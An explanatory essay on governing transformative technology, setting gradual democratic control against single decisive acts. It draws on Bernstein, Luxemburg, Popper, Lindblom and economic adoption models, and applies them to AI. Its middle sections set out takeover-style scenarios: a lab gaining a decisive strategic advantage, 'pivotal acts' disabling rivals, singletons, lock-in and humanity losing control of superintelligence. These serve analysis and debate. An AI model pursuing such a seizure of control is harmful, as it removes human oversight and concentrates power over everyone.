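# Gradual democratic control or one decisive intervention in governing transformative technology

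## What exactly is being compared?

Gradual democratic control and decisive intervention are two ways for a society to govern a technology powerful enough to remake its economy. Supporters of gradual control want elected governments and other accountable bodies to build up control over many years, one law or agreement at a time, and to change course when a measure fails. Supporters of decisive intervention want to settle the matter with a single act, such as starting a revolution, signing a treaty, transferring ownership or gaining a technical lead that nobody else can match.

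Socialists in the 1890s argued over whether to win control of industrial machinery through parliaments or take it in a revolution. In 2026 much of the argument is about artificial intelligence. Some people want legislatures to increase their control over AI companies year by year. Others expect the time for that to run out, and think somebody has to decide in one step who controls the most capable systems, or whether anyone builds them at all. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "gradual" can describe a technology, a political programme or a company's release schedule, and "democratic" is just as ambiguous.

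### The basic terms

A transformative technology changes what a society can produce on the scale of the industrial revolution. The usual example is the steam-powered machinery that spread through Britain from the mid-eighteenth century. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because most readers took this to mean a smaller change, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

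Electricity falls short of that standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, class it as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses and wide spillover effects, and reserve the term "production revolution" for the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, transformed war and diplomacy but have few economic uses.

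Productive capacity is the machines, resources, knowledge and organisation with which people make goods and services. *Productive capacities*, a page from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), includes entrepreneurial skill and the links between producers as well as physical resources. A government that seizes a factory therefore does not automatically acquire the engineers and suppliers it needs to control production. In AI, much of the capacity is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the systems. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, though its data miss some chips.

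Gradual democratic control is control gained in many steps, each open to correction by elected or otherwise accountable bodies. For example, a legislature might pass an AI safety law every year. The first law makes companies report accidents. The second, drawing on those reports, requires outside audits, and the third drops an audit rule that turned out to be useless. Accountability makes this democratic because the people affected can learn what their rulers do, judge it, and replace or overrule them.

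A decisive intervention is a single act or settlement meant to fix who controls a technology, or whether anyone builds it. It can be peaceful and democratic. For example, a legislature could move a block of shares in every large AI company into a public fund with one vote. A bill by US senator Bernie Sanders concerns a public stake of this kind.

### Four questions that run together

People arguing about gradualism tend to conflate four questions, though answering one does not settle the others: how fast the technology changes, how large each political step is, who takes the step, and whether anyone can undo it.

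The pace of a technology does not determine whether the political response is gradual or decisive. Britain's industrial revolution took about a century. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that AI could bring about many major technologies within years or decades. A parliament can nationalise a slow-moving industry overnight or regulate a fast-moving one through many small rules, though some of the rules may arrive late.

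The size of a step is how much of the question of control a single act tries to settle. Small steps can add up to the same result as a large one. Two countries might end up with the same public stake in the same companies, one by passing a single statute and the other by buying a few shares a year.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale from zero to five for how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. Its running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people. At level 0, the company writes the rules itself. At level 1, it consults the public and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, members of the public, perhaps an assembly chosen by lot, produce finished rules that the company may amend or veto only on grounds fixed in advance. At level 3, the company loses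 its veto. At level 4, a preset trigger, such as the deployment of a new model, starts a binding process without the company having to call for it. At level 5, the public also decides, through a system of checks and balances, when and how such processes run. The scale doesn't measure the size of the decision, so a company could let an assembly make a binding choice about one trivial setting while still deciding alone, at level 0, on something that affects everyone alive.

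Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Electricity meets this test, because cutting it off now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. Yet it spread piecemeal over decades, so a gradual change isn't necessarily reversible. Control of a technology can be easier to reverse than the technology itself, since many governments could change who owns the power company but none could sensibly abolish electricity.

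| Step | Size | Who takes it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly AI safety law | Small, repeated | An elected legislature | Yes, at the next session |
| A company releasing its models in stages | Small, repeated | The company alone | Only while no outsider holds a copy |
| A one-time transfer of shares | Large, single | An elected legislature | Yes, by a later vote, at some cost |
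| One laboratory disabling its rivals | Large, single | The laboratory alone | Probably not, if the rivals cannot recover |

The table has no column for pace because pace describes the technology, not the step. Any of the four steps could happen whether AI was advancing slowly or quickly.

Staged release is the case that people most easily mistake for democratic gradualism. The developer releases larger and more powerful versions one at a time, studying how people use each before releasing the next. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, note that the intervals can also give society time to adapt and to protect vulnerable systems. This process is gradual and may be prudent, but nobody outside the company has a vote. A limited release can also become irreversible by accident. Meta restricted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its LLaMA model to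 approved researchers, but someone leaked them publicly online within about a week.

The legislature's steps in the table are easier to undo, but democratic decisions aren't always reversible. If voters approved publishing a powerful model's weights, they could not retrieve the copies by voting differently at the next election.

### A leap, a transfer or a halt

Decisive interventions differ enough that a defence of one may be useless for another. One kind is a leap forward, in which a single actor builds something so capable that no rival can catch up. Its defenders must show that the builder can control the system and that everyone else has reason to trust the builder. A transfer of ownership keeps the technology running under a new owner, so its defenders must show that the new owner will do better than the old one. A halt stops the technology from being built, and its defenders must argue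 that the danger outweighs the lost benefits and that the ban will hold.

The forecasts behind them differ too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task) gains overwhelming power. Under the "extinction" doctrine, humanity loses control of such a system. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. A leap forward makes little sense unless the operators stay in charge of the system, as the dominance doctrine holds. The case for a halt rests mostly on the extinction doctrine. A transfer of shares fits best with the replacement doctrine, since shares are worth having only if people still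 honour them.

The leap forward depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. How large that lead must be depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with nuclear missiles can devastate its enemies without being able to rule them. In the dominance doctrine, the lead comes from AI that does AI research. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a small head start widens by itself, and the leader can turn it into weapons that easily disarm everyone else. Amadori and colleagues add that the holder could then stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by attack. Some writers on AI risk have discussed steps of this kind as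 "pivotal acts", single acts by one actor that are large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path.

A lasting lead could produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone came to accept and enforce. A singleton could solve problems, especially arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But its failures would have no outside check. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to emigrate, no neighbour could overtake it, and reformers could not point to somewhere better, all of which are possible when a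 single country ruins itself today.

The term "singleton" refers to an outcome, however it comes about. Bostrom writes that a singleton might come from one actor's technological breakthrough, but also that broad support for one could build gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the de facto world government without anyone formally establishing one.

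### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. Writers also use the word for things that are only hard to change. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still the standard, fits the weaker sense that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, because so many people use it that switching has become very hard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes lock-in from path dependence, in which history channels later choices. One example it gives of path dependence is the split between AI models that anyone can download and models that companies keep behind their own interfaces, which already shapes how people adopt and govern AI.

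The strong sense concerns values and institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It defines AGI as AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In Forethought's sketch of how this could work, a dominant government trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over the machines that police and defend the country. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted.

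Such a regime might last because nobody can change it or because nobody with power wants to. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it by probability, with the long-run outcome notably uncertain before lock-in and far fewer outcomes likely afterwards. Their definition includes rulers who could give up some control at any time but never will, a case that Forethought regards as central. For citizens without power over those rulers, this differs little in practice from a regime that nobody can change.

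Lock-in can happen without a decisive act. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant actor who at first secures only enough stability to last a few decades, then extends it to centuries, so there is no single moment when values become fixed. They also think lock-in is not always bad. A society might make an institution resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and so lock in the power to correct mistakes.

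### Two meanings of "democratising" AI

When companies promise to democratise AI, they usually mean that more people will get to use it. Seger and colleagues identify four senses of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over how society governs it. The first three are about access, which the public may decide to restrict if it has influence over governance. For example, a drug-discovery tool directly benefits a fairly small circle of researchers, and others could use it to find new toxins, so voters might well license a few laboratories to run it and share out the medicines. Seger and colleagues hold that governance should take precedence where the senses conflict, because wide access has value only insofar as it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

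*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), takes a contrary view. Its author puts individual liberty first and fears that a single AI under a democratic government would force everyone to live as the majority wished. The essay argues that liberty survives today partly because power is spread fairly evenly, so the aim should be for many people to have their own AI. The disagreement is about what protects a minority. Constitutional rights might do so, and Ovadya and colleagues count rights and the rule of law as part of what democracy often means. But the essay's author worries that whoever controls a superintelligence could grant or withhold such rights at will.

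The essay's plan is to spread AI gradually. Everyone first receives a capable but not superintelligent assistant. Developers then make an improvement small enough that the new generation could not defeat all the older systems combined, everyone receives that, and the cycle repeats. A developer that withheld the latest version would face a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. The author gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of working and would prefer a halt. The author also concedes that even these small steps would need a binding international agreement, with monitoring of chips and some means of shutting down the data centres of anyone who broke it.

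## Why gain control of a powerful technology step by step?

Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist, made one of the fullest early cases for gradual control in *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899). Many members of his party, the Social Democrats, expected capitalism to collapse soon and hoped to take over the economy when it did. Bernstein did not expect a collapse. He thought workers were already gaining control of industry through laws, unions, co-operatives and votes, and that the party should continue this work. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom later gave reasons for moving in small steps that a non-socialist could accept, and economists have expressed part of the argument mathematically.

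### Control already being won

Bernstein (1909) wrote in *Evolutionary Socialism* that the privileges of capitalists in all advanced countries were "yielding step by step to democratic organisations". He pointed to factory laws, local councils that had become more democratic and taken on more work, and the lifting of legal restrictions on unions and co-operative shops. He added that public authorities had begun to consider labour standards in the work they commissioned.

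Each of these measures gave somebody else a say in a decision that an owner used to make alone, such as the length of the working day, though none made workers the owners of anything large. Unions did this inside the workplace, and Bernstein called them "the democratic element in industry". He wanted them to be partners in a business and never its sole masters, because a union that ran a whole industry could exploit its monopoly at everyone else's expense. His critic Rosa Luxemburg replied that unions could do little more than fight over wages and hours.

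Bernstein drew some of his best evidence from two laws. He quoted Karl Marx's *Capital*, which credits England's Factory Law of 1847 with the "physical and moral regeneration" of Lancashire's textile workers. A year later, revolutionary France imposed a twelve-hour limit for all workers in all factories at once. Marx admired the sweep of the French law, but Bernstein notes that it went unenforced for a generation. Two laws are thin evidence, and the way they were passed may not explain the difference, because England already had factory inspectors to enforce its law. But an earlier, more modest law had created the inspectors' jobs in 1833, which somewhat supports Bernstein's case for gradual change.

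Bernstein had similar plans for local government. Towns would run local monopolies themselves, buy land from its owners, and write union-approved wages and hours into their contracts. He admitted that this would be "patch-work" as long as more than three-quarters of Germany elected its councils under rules that favoured the better-off. His gradualism therefore depended on ordinary people having the vote, or being strong enough to win it. He granted that revolutions work faster when a privileged minority is blocking the way, but he thought legislation was better at building economic arrangements that last.

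### Mistakes that people can find and undo

Popper's version of the argument is about error. In chapter nine of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts "utopian" with "piecemeal" social engineering. A utopian engineer decides what the ideal society looks like and draws up a blueprint for all of it before acting. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils in existing society and tackles them one institution at a time, perhaps with a new kind of health insurance or a court to arbitrate disputes. Popper had drawn the same contrast in a 1940 lecture, which the blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints.

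Laid out as premises and a conclusion, his argument is this:

1. Every large reform contains mistakes that its designers did not foresee.
2. A government that changes one institution at a time can tell which change caused a bad result.
3. A mistake in one institution does limited damage, and the government can usually put it right.
4. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change did the harm, and has no working arrangement to return to.
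5. Therefore governments should change one institution at a time.

Popper adds a political reason why sweeping plans go uncorrected. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so its rulers have to ignore complaints. When they suppress the unreasonable complaints, they also suppress the reasonable ones, which would have shown them what was going wrong. Even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether a policy was working. Powerful people also come to depend on the plan's success and defend it whatever the results.

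For Popper, a project could be both piecemeal and enormous, provided it dealt with an identifiable evil and did not require reconstructing society as a whole. In 1940, with Europe at war, he described setting up international institutions to prevent armed aggression as "not even a very difficult problem".

The argument for gradual control assumes that a change will stay inside one institution, which is a weak assumption for a transformative technology. A new penal code mostly affects courts and prisons, but steam power changed factories, towns, families and armies, and no government could have introduced it to only one of them. This creates a problem for supporters of both gradual control and decisive intervention. Popper objected to sweeping changes whose consequences nobody can calculate, and a company that rapidly deploys a transformative technology is making such a change, even if no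 politician planned it.

### Knowledge that comes from trying

Small steps might be worth taking even if nobody made avoidable mistakes, because they produce information. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the official could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The official would then list all possible policies, including abolishing markets and abolishing all public controls, compare them using economic theory, and choose the best.

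No official has the time or knowledge to do this. A real official would pick a fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare the few policies that came to mind, most of them familiar from old disputes. The official would rely on the results of similar small steps in the past rather than on a grand theory, and would settle questions of value while choosing between policies. If one policy might hold prices steadier while another risked less unemployment, choosing between them would mean deciding how much unemployment to risk for stable prices. Lindblom calls the comprehensive method "root" and the everyday one "branch", according to *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah teaching notes. Officials who use the branch method expect only partial success, so they expect to repeat the process many times.

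The argument that Lindblom and Popper share needs only three premises:

1. Nobody can predict the effects of an unfamiliar policy by reasoning alone.
2. Small steps, taken under ordinary conditions, produce evidence about what further steps would do.
3. This evidence costs less than the evidence from a failed transformation.
4. Therefore a society that wants to know how to govern something new should begin with small steps.

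The obvious objection to the second premise is that a small experiment might teach nothing about a large change. Socialism in one village, for example, wouldn't show how a socialist country would work. Popper agreed about the village, because it would be cut off from normal social conditions. But he thought people run useful experiments inside a working society all the time, whenever a government introduces a new tax or somebody opens a shop. Engineers do design whole factories from blueprints, but Popper said they can do so because earlier engineers made all kinds of mistakes on earlier machines and improved them a little at a time.

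By the same reasoning, the branch method works best when there is a record to consult. An official dealing with inflation can study many past inflations. With a new technology there is almost no record at first, so the early steps are both more valuable and less reliable as guides.

### Renewed consent, and practice at governing

A programme that takes thirty years will outlast many of the people who voted for it. Popper uses this point against utopian plans in particular. Ideals change during a long upheaval, so the society that one generation is suffering to build may be one that the next generation doesn't want. Bernstein quotes France's democratic constitution of 1793 to similar effect: "No generation can bind the next to its laws." The argument from consent might be put like this:

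1. Control over a powerful technology is legitimate only while the people it affects accept it.
2. Over the years that a large change takes, their wishes alter and new people come of age.
3. A series of steps gives them repeated chances to stop or change direction, whereas a settlement designed to be final gives them one chance at most.
4. Therefore legitimate control should come in steps.

Bernstein thought the vote made those chances real. He called voters "virtually partners in the community" and expected them to become actual partners. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had at first found universal male suffrage useful, but in 1878 he had a law passed to suppress socialist organisations. Voters kept electing socialists, and the law lapsed in 1890.

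Popper thought that small reforms also win agreement more easily. People who can't agree on the ideal society can often agree that a particular evil exists, because those who suffer from it can say so and nobody else would want to change places with them. Lindblom's argument relies on organised interests. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, an article about his theory, he held that every important interest has a watchdog, so if officials overlook something, somebody will complain and the next round of policy can take account of it.

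But step-by-step democratic control can leave some people with no one to guard their interests. Bernstein himself wrote that the inhabitants of colonies had only a conditional right to the land they occupied, and those inhabitants could not object by voting in Germany. Regular elections renew the consent of the electorate, but a transformative technology also affects foreigners and people not yet born, who may never get a say in a long series of national votes.

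Bernstein's most distinctive argument concerns the competence of the people in charge:

1. Running an industry takes skills and rules that people learn mostly by doing it.
2. Limited responsibilities let them learn while their mistakes are still cheap.
3. People who gain complete control suddenly have to learn while everything depends on them.
4. Therefore people should take control of an industry by degrees.

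His evidence came from *Industrial Democracy*, a study of English trade unions by Sidney and Beatrice Webb. The unions had been free to experiment with self-government for over seventy years. They began with rules that suited a small club, under which officials went unpaid, delegates had to vote as instructed and the centre had little power. As the unions grew, they found that these cherished rules held them back, and they ended up with representative assemblies, paid officials and a central government that could act. Bernstein inferred that the more suddenly self-governing bodies gained their freedom, the more numerous and violent their experiments would be, and the greater their mistakes. Towns that seized every local business in an upheaval would mostly get "empty husks", and would have to lease them to associations that could run them.

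Because productive capacity includes skill and organisation, this is perhaps the hardest of the four arguments for supporters of a sudden transfer to answer.

 

The argument assumes that people have time to learn. English unions had seventy years in which nobody else used their industry to gain lasting control over them.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Trying something before committing to it keeps the choice open until more is known. Economists can put a figure on this benefit, which they call option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that people could either preserve or develop. If nobody can restore the land afterwards, and people expect to learn more about its value, developing it now gives up the chance to act on what they learn. That loss counts against developing now,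 even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

Suppose a new technology is worth +10 to a society if it is safe and -100 if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Once the society has fully adopted it, the decision cannot be undone. A harmless trial would reveal whether the technology is safe, but would subtract 3 from the society's payoff.

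| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | +10 | -100 | -12 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial, then decide | +7 | -3 | +5 |

The average for full adoption is 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 100 = -12. A society that had to decide today should therefore refuse, even though the technology is probably safe. With a trial first, it adopts the technology only if the result is good, and the average rises to 0.8 × 7 - 0.2 × 3 = 5. The trial would be worth running as long as it lowered the average by less than 8, the average gain from adopting the technology only when it is safe.

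Going slowly has option value only if people learn something before they commit. The example also assumes that the trial is harmless and always gives the right result, and that the society is still free to choose when the result comes in. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer.

### Faster growth, slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning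 less.

The results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. The second is that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. For instance, a system that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation.

A planner who wants the best average outcome should switch a sector to the new technology once the following is true:

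> extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × lifetime loss from getting stuck

As the years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption becomes worthwhile first in sectors with little potential for damage and last in the most dangerous ones. It is therefore gradual, and typically starts slowly before speeding up.

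Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

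A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because a sector stuck with a harmful technology suffers a loss that grows along with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 500, about seven times as large. The benefits grow too, but a short delay sacrifices only a small share of them, because most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future.

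The slowdown takes time to appear. With these numbers, the model's formula gives about 5% adoption in year 20 for the faster technology and 3% for the slower one, because the faster one is already more useful. By year 40 the order has reversed, with the faster technology in about 30% of sectors and the slower one in nearly 80%.

The result also depends on the damages being large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution because nobody knows the parameters' true values, and they note that quicker adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

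The model's planner also never faces an election, so the model supports gradual adoption but leaves open who should control it. It does give a reason for someone other than the companies to have a say, because firms bear only part of the damage they might cause and so adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, for example if a social media company profits from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. One remedy is a tax on use, set separately for each sector. Another is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology whenever they like and bars high-risk ones from using it until a set date. A single statute could impose this ban overnight, so gradual adoption may require a sudden change in the law.

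### Harms that show up only in use

In the Acemoglu and Lensman model, society learns about harms at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) examines the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only through use and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but are much worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behaviour. A social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short test and still do damage once everyone was using it.

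Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 26% chance that it also does damage of 40 in each. The expected net benefit per period is 10 - 0.26 × 40 = -0.4, so a planner who could not learn whether the technology was harmful would reject it. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so full adoption would show for certain whether it is harmful.

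If the society can withdraw the technology, it should adopt it everywhere at once. It loses 0.4 on average in the first period, then gains an average of 0.74 × 10 = 7.4 in the second by keeping the technology only if it is safe, for a total of 7. Adopting it in half the economy first is worth only 3.3, because half the time a harm would go unnoticed and the society would then adopt the technology everywhere.

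If the society cannot withdraw, full adoption brings an average loss of 0.4 in both periods. Starting with half the economy, and extending the technology to the rest unless harm appears, is worth about 1.35, so a limited start now is better than either full adoption or refusal. Gans finds more generally that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and can persuade a pessimist to try the technology on a limited scale.

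When people can learn about a technology only by using it, the case for small steps depends heavily on irreversibility, and also on how much a small trial reveals. If use in a tenth of the economy were enough to expose any harm, starting there would be worth 7.36 in the reversible case, slightly more than adopting everywhere. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

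### Gradualism about AI today

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply much of this reasoning to AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Because experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help whether AI turns out to be mundane, extremely dangerous or something in between. They call this approach resilience. It includes stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside government.

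"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with drastic interventions, especially attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. It argues that such a policy is brittle because it has to keep working everywhere, and a single leaked model could defeat it. The policy would also concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few systems, so one flaw could affect them all. If the fears behind the policy proved wrong, society would have accepted these harms for nothing. The argument depends partly on a forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, so someone who expects much faster change has less reason to accept it.

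Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reaches a similar position even though he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. He added that officials need more confidence in a forecast before imposing it on millions of people than they would need for a private bet.

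Ball's main worry is path dependence. Early rules shape the industry that grows up around them, and could help bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. He gives the example of openly available AI models. They might be a valuable check on a handful of giant companies, in which case rules that hindered them would be a serious mistake, or they might turn out to be terrible. He doesn't think anyone knows yet, so he favours small steps now over large ones.

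This complicates the case made by Bernstein and Popper, who tended to assume that a legislature could reverse a small step. If early rules are hard to remove, passing many of them quickly may leave governments with fewer options. But waiting also has a drawback, because unelected companies keep making decisions in the meantime. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making developers liable for damage after it occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand, though a lawsuit is of little use if nobody survives the harm or can afford to repair it. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build their capacity to regulate now, before they know exactly which rules they will need.

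Ball still supports early action where the threat is well defined, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, and thinks transparency rules and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI. The next year, after seeing what new "reasoning" models could do, he supported its successor, SB 53.

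## Why have others argued for one decisive transition?

Bernstein expected small gains in control to add up to socialism. Rosa Luxemburg thought they never would, because each one left the owners in charge of production and the state on their side. She moved to Germany in 1898, aged 27, and made her name in Bernstein's party with a point-by-point reply, *Reform or Revolution*, which began to appear in a Leipzig newspaper that September.

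More than a century later, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that small steps would fail with AI too, for a different reason. However careful one developer is, the next may be careless. Others who worried about AI disputed his conclusion, and much of their debate is about whether one actor should ever try to settle the matter alone.

### Reforms that leave the owners in charge

Luxemburg called the daily struggle for better conditions the party's only means of working towards its goal of winning political power and abolishing wage labour. But she objected to treating reforms as a substitute for that goal. In her view, workers who fought for a shorter day learned both how to organise and how little they could change in this way, which prepared them to take power.

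Luxemburg's main claim is that reform and revolution differ in content, whatever their speed. A revolution creates a legal order, and later reforms adjust that order without replacing it. People who choose reform alone have therefore chosen what she called "a different goal", a capitalism with fewer abuses, rather than a slower road to socialism.

She supported this with a comparison to serfdom. A medieval lord's power over a serf consisted largely of legal rights, such as the right to unpaid labour or to the serf's best cattle, and a reformer could at least imagine abolishing those rights one at a time. But no law orders people to work in a factory; they do it because they own no machines and need the wages. She compared Bernstein to a policeman in a Russian story who seizes a rascal by the collar and finds that the man has no collar, because reformers had no such law to repeal.

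One objection is that laws do protect the owner's factory, and a parliament can change them. Luxemburg answered that no law could give workers the means of production within capitalist society. This is close to true by definition, since a country whose parliament had handed its factories to the workers would no longer be capitalist. The important question is whether the owners would let parliament do it.

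Luxemburg was sure that the owners of capital and their allies in the state would sacrifice the democratic forms of parliament as soon as the population began to use them for its own interests. As evidence that capitalism could manage without democracy, she pointed out that it had prospered in Russia under an absolute monarch. In Germany, universal male suffrage had served to unite small states, and the liberal middle class had done little to win it. In Belgium, workers had won the vote against middle-class opposition.

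These cases show that owners can live without democracy, but not that they always abolish it when it threatens them. The Belgian case even slightly supports Bernstein's view, because workers there gained a reform that the people in power didn't want.

### The limits of unions, co-operatives and factory laws

Luxemburg examined each of the institutions through which Bernstein said workers were gaining control. She argued that wages depend on the demand for labour, its supply and its productivity, none of which unions control. A union can make sure its members get the going rate. If it tries to influence production methods, it will usually oppose new machines, because they make its members' skills less valuable. If it fixes output and prices together with employers, the two sides form a cartel against buyers. She called union work a "labour of Sisyphus", after the mythical king who had to keep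 rolling a stone uphill, but she also thought workers couldn't do without it.

Co-operative factories had a different problem. Workers who own a factory still have to compete to sell its goods, so they must drive themselves as hard as a capitalist would or go out of business. A co-operative could escape this if it had guaranteed customers, such as the members of a co-operative shop. That might work for bread, but co-operatives could not take over mining, oil or shipbuilding this way.

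Bernstein's ally Konrad Schmidt hoped that legislation would strip owners of their rights one by one, until each merely administered a business that society controlled. Luxemburg replied that the opposite was happening, since owners in companies with shareholders were giving up the work of administration and keeping the profits. She wrote that even the best factory law contained no more socialism than a local rule about cleaning the streets.

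She expected union work to become harder and the workers' share of wealth to keep shrinking, yet real wages in Britain and Germany rose several-fold over the next century. Higher wages don't refute her main claim, which was about who controls production.

She also argued that every reform, besides being insufficient, strengthened the legal and political wall between capitalism and socialism, and that only a revolution could knock it down. Bernstein asked why, in that case, socialists shouldn't try to stop reforms. She answered that workers needed democratic rights to organise and to understand their own interests. So the same reform could strengthen both the wall and the people who would one day break it. That is possible, but she offered no way of telling which effect would be larger.

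### Taking power too early

Bernstein had warned that workers might gain power before they could use it. Luxemburg began her reply by distinguishing a mass movement from a conspiracy. Followers of the French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui wanted a small group to seize power by surprise, and such a group could easily strike at the wrong time. Luxemburg argued that a whole class could not take power at a random moment, because millions of people would act together only when the old order was already breaking down.

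She also denied that the change could happen "in one happy act". Workers would probably take power and lose it more than once during a long struggle, so the first attempts were bound to look premature afterwards. But those attempts would teach them how to keep power later, so a movement that put them off until it was ready would never become ready.

Bernstein wanted workers to learn to govern in unions and town councils, but Luxemburg thought they could learn some lessons only by fighting for state power. Her argument is a good answer to someone who always advises waiting, but it works only if a defeated movement survives and can use what it learned to try again. In January 1919, Luxemburg did not think Germans were ready for a socialist revolution. An uprising broke out in Berlin anyway, and the government put it down with the help of far-right paramilitaries, who murdered Luxemburg and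 others.

Her decisive transition was therefore less sudden than the word "revolution" suggests. Taking power was decisive because it changed who made the rules, but rebuilding the economy would take much longer. She thought a workers' government might even buy out the landlords peacefully, as Marx had once suggested for England.

### Which premises need capitalism?

Several of Luxemburg's premises apply only to capitalism. She believed its crises would get worse, that the labour market limited what unions could win, and that employers' power depended on workers' lack of property. A reader who rejects Marxist economics can reject all three.

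Other premises would apply to any group with entrenched control of production, including a planning ministry in a socialist state:

- People in control accept rules that leave them in control and resist rules that don't.
- They may abandon democratic procedures that threaten their position.
- An official body that depends on them will tend to regulate in their interest.
- A movement that lives on small concessions can start to value the concessions more than its original aim. Luxemburg expected this to happen to her own party if it made immediate results its priority.

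She treated these as near certainties, but they are more plausible as tendencies, since some ruling groups have given up power peacefully. Still, a gradualist who wants to control a powerful industry should be able to explain why its owners will accept the later steps, when these begin to take away their position.

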